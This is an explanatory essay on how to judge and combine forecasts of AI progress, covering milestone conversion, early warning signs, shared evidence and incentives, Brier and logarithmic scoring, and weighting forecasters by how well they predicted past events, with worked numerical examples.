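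The next step is to convert the forecast to a milestone that other people have forecast. In August, for example, Kokotajlo's medians were November 2027 for the Automated Coder and the end of 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. With the same 13-month gap, someone who expects an Automated Coder in mid-2028 should expect a Superhuman AI Researcher around mid-2029. The gap depends on the pace of progress, so it would shrink to six or seven months if progress were twice as fast. It is safer to try several conversions and keep the range. Before converting a survey forecast, it is important to check the exact question, because wording alone can move the date by decades.

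### Assumptions and early signs

A forecast is easier to judge when you know what result would count against each of its main assumptions. The table lists the main assumptions of the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The second column gives my suggestions for results that would count against each assumption.

| Assumption | What would count against it |
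|---|---|
| AI keeps improving at about twice its earlier pace | Anthropic's next few models fall back to the pace from before October 2025 |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Company figures show that computing power for experiments had grown much faster than before |
| Research taste improves about as quickly as other abilities | Scores on open-ended research problems hardly rise for six months |
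| Anthropic's data are representative | Other leading companies report similar use of AI but no faster progress |
| Nobody deliberately slows progress | A law or an agreement between companies that does so |

The last row differs from the others because, if a government halts AI development, the forecast's condition isn't met. The forecast is then void, and its author should get neither credit nor blame. Forecasters could abuse this by blaming every delay on regulation, so the condition needs to be defined as precisely as the event being forecast.

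An early sign helps to judge a forecast only if the forecaster expects it and a sceptic doesn't. Nearly everyone expected AI to have little effect on GDP by 2026, so being right about that doesn't show whose forecasts are better. Greenblatt's schedule for Anthropic does include useful signs, with AI usually completing a day of an engineer's work in March 2026 and two weeks' work in June, both earlier than Greenblatt himself expected.

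Greenblatt proposed testing this by halving METR's time horizon, since tasks inside a company are harder for AI than METR's. Recent public models have a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, which halves to 20. By April 2026, Redwood Research thought the horizon should be divided by two or three, which gives 13 to 20 hours. With either divisor, the best public models of the autumn fall between the schedule's levels for March and June. The evidence is mixed, because Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead and its staff may already work faster than the schedule requires.

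A forecast should also change as time passes and the predicted event doesn't happen. A company that gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027 must put some of that chance on earlier dates, and Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic must have given it a chance of more than 25% of arriving before October 2026. As far as outsiders know, it did not arrive. If the chance was 25%, the chance of arrival by early 2027 is now (50 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or one in three. A forecaster who still says 50% must have found a new reason for optimism.

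AI can now estimate the probability of such early signs cheaply. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, and that general models such as Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. But nobody yet knows how well AI does on less conventional questions, including conditional ones, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Most of the interesting questions about AI timelines are of that type.

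### Shared sources, incentives and selection

Forecasts that agree may rest on the same evidence. Many of those from November 2026, for example, rest on METR's report. A reader can check for this by asking what each forecaster would predict if the shared source turned out to be wrong. If they would all go back to predicting 2029, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

Todd's results suggest discounting AI companies' forecasts rather than dismissing them. People often dismiss these forecasts because the companies have an interest in making their products look powerful. Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply the wait a company predicts by one to three. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted powerful AI in early 2027, about 22 months later, so the rule would put it between early 2027 and late 2030. This estimate should carry little weight, because the rule was derived from much shorter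 forecasts.

Forecasters can also err by adjusting too much for incentives. Many of the AI Digest's respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny. The companies did report them, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

People tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose 200 commentators each make a different bold prediction, and each prediction has a 2% chance of coming true. On average four will be right, and if the predictions are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be. Schmidt deserves credit for predicting AI's success in mathematics, but we would need a list of all his predictions from 2025, including the forgotten ones, to tell how much.

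### Scoring a probability

Two formulas are in common use for scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

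Lower scores are better for both. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. Under both formulas, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

In the AI Digest's questions on OpenAI's risk ratings, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, and their average logarithmic score is 0.72. Both averages are slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored, although two of the three medians were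 above 50%.

The formulas differ most when something happens that a forecaster considered very unlikely. Todd's 7% for mathematics gets a Brier score of 0.86, and a forecast of 1% would get 0.98, which is only slightly worse. The logarithmic scores for these forecasts are 2.7 and 4.6, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad score. The logarithmic score seems more suitable for dangerous events, because it matters whether people thought them improbable or ruled them out.

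### Greenblatt's 25% against a forecast of 60%

In January 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of reaching the tenfold labour milestone by January 2027 at 25%. Suppose that on the same day an invented forecaster, Maya, put it at 60%, using Greenblatt's definition of the milestone.

| Outcome in January 2027 | Greenblatt's Brier score | Maya's Brier score | Greenblatt's logarithmic score | Maya's logarithmic score |
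|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Milestone not reached | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Maya wins clearly if the milestone arrives and Greenblatt if it doesn't, but either result would be only weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If it arrives, the outcome was 2.4 times as likely on Maya's view as on Greenblatt's (0.6 ÷ 0.25), and a reader who had considered both views equally plausible should have 71% confidence in Maya's. If it doesn't, the outcome was 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view (0.75 ÷ 0.4), and the same reader should have 65% confidence in his.

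Luck explains why the change is so small. Even if 25% was the right probability, Maya would get the better score a quarter of the time. The evidence would typically favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1 only after about a dozen independent questions on which the two were as far apart as they were here. Questions from one period of fast progress are far from independent, so a dozen of those would not be enough.

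The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's prediction, which Greenblatt gave a 6% chance of coming true. Assuming Anthropic meant 50%, the ratio is only 1.9 in Greenblatt's favour (0.94 ÷ 0.5) if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, but 8.3 in Anthropic's favour (0.5 ÷ 0.06) if it does. A forecaster deserves much more credit for being right against a confident consensus than for correctly expecting nothing dramatic.

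People may disagree about which row of the table applies. Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest that Maya may already have won, but METR's estimate of the company's pace implies an uplift of only about four. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that the milestone has truly been reached by the deadline would expect Brier scores of 0.26 for Greenblatt and 0.28 for Maya, which is close to a draw. The expected scores are equal if that chance is 42.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

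Greenblatt's score also depends on which of his forecasts is used. He soon moved the date by which he saw a 25% chance from January to October 2027, so his revised chance for January must have been lower. If it was 15%, reaching the milestone by January would give him a Brier score of 0.72 instead of 0.56.

### Weighing an early and a late forecaster

Readers usually have to combine conflicting forecasts, and they can use the same ratios as weights. For example, two more invented people, Emma and Frank, forecast in early 2025 when AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs. Emma expected it soon and Frank much later. Both also gave probabilities at the time for three things that have since happened.

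| By the end of 2026 | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 40% of a set of real freelance projects | 40% | 10% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, if the first has happened | 30% | 15% |
| AI still can't do nearly all remote jobs, if the first two have happened | 80% | 99% |
| All three | 9.6% | 1.5% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Emma gave the actual course of events about 6.5 times the probability that Frank did, so a reader who began by trusting them equally should now give Emma a weight of 87% and Frank 13%. The third row favors Frank a little because the milestone has not yet arrived, which always helps whoever forecast a later date, but the other two rows outweigh it.

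The second and third probabilities have to be estimated as if the earlier events had happened. Emma might have given the maths problem only 15% on its own, but 30% after learning that AI was doing well at freelance work. Multiplying the separate probabilities would treat the events as independent, when one period of fast progress could cause them all.

The weights then apply to Emma's and Frank's current forecasts. Suppose Emma now gives AI a 65% chance of doing nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2028, and Frank gives it 25%. Equal weights produce a combined forecast of 45%, and the new weights produce 60%. This doesn't count the evidence twice, because the current forecasts reflect how each of them interprets the events, while the weights reflect how well each predicted them.

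Weights of 87% and 13% are probably too lopsided, because Emma could have been right about freelance projects and maths for reasons that have little to do with whole jobs. A simple correction is to take the square root of the ratio between the weights. This reduces the ratio from 6.5 to about 2.5, Emma's weight to 72% and the combined forecast to 54%. The size of the correction is a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks benchmarks are almost useless for predicting whether AI can do whole jobs would shrink the ratio further.

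Forecasters seldom give probabilities for the same events, but readers can sometimes estimate the missing ones from the forecasters' percentiles. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, which implies about 16% by November 2027 if the probability rises evenly in between. If the Automated Coder arrives by November 2027, Kokotajlo's August forecast will have given that outcome about three times the probability that Lifland's did. If it doesn't, Lifland's will have given the outcome 1.7 times the probability that Kokotajlo's did.

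When an event surprises every forecaster on a reader's list, the reader should look for people who are not on it. One such surprise has already happened. An AI-driven pace as fast as METR's report implies had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's August settings, and even less under the other two forecasters'. Suppose the figures were 3.5% for Kokotajlo and 1% for Lifland. A reader who had weighted only those two, and equally, would now give Kokotajlo a weight of 78%. But suppose the reader had given a weight of 10% to some third view, on which such a pace had a 20% chance, and had split the rest evenly. The third view would now have half of the total weight, Kokotajlo 39% and Lifland 11%.
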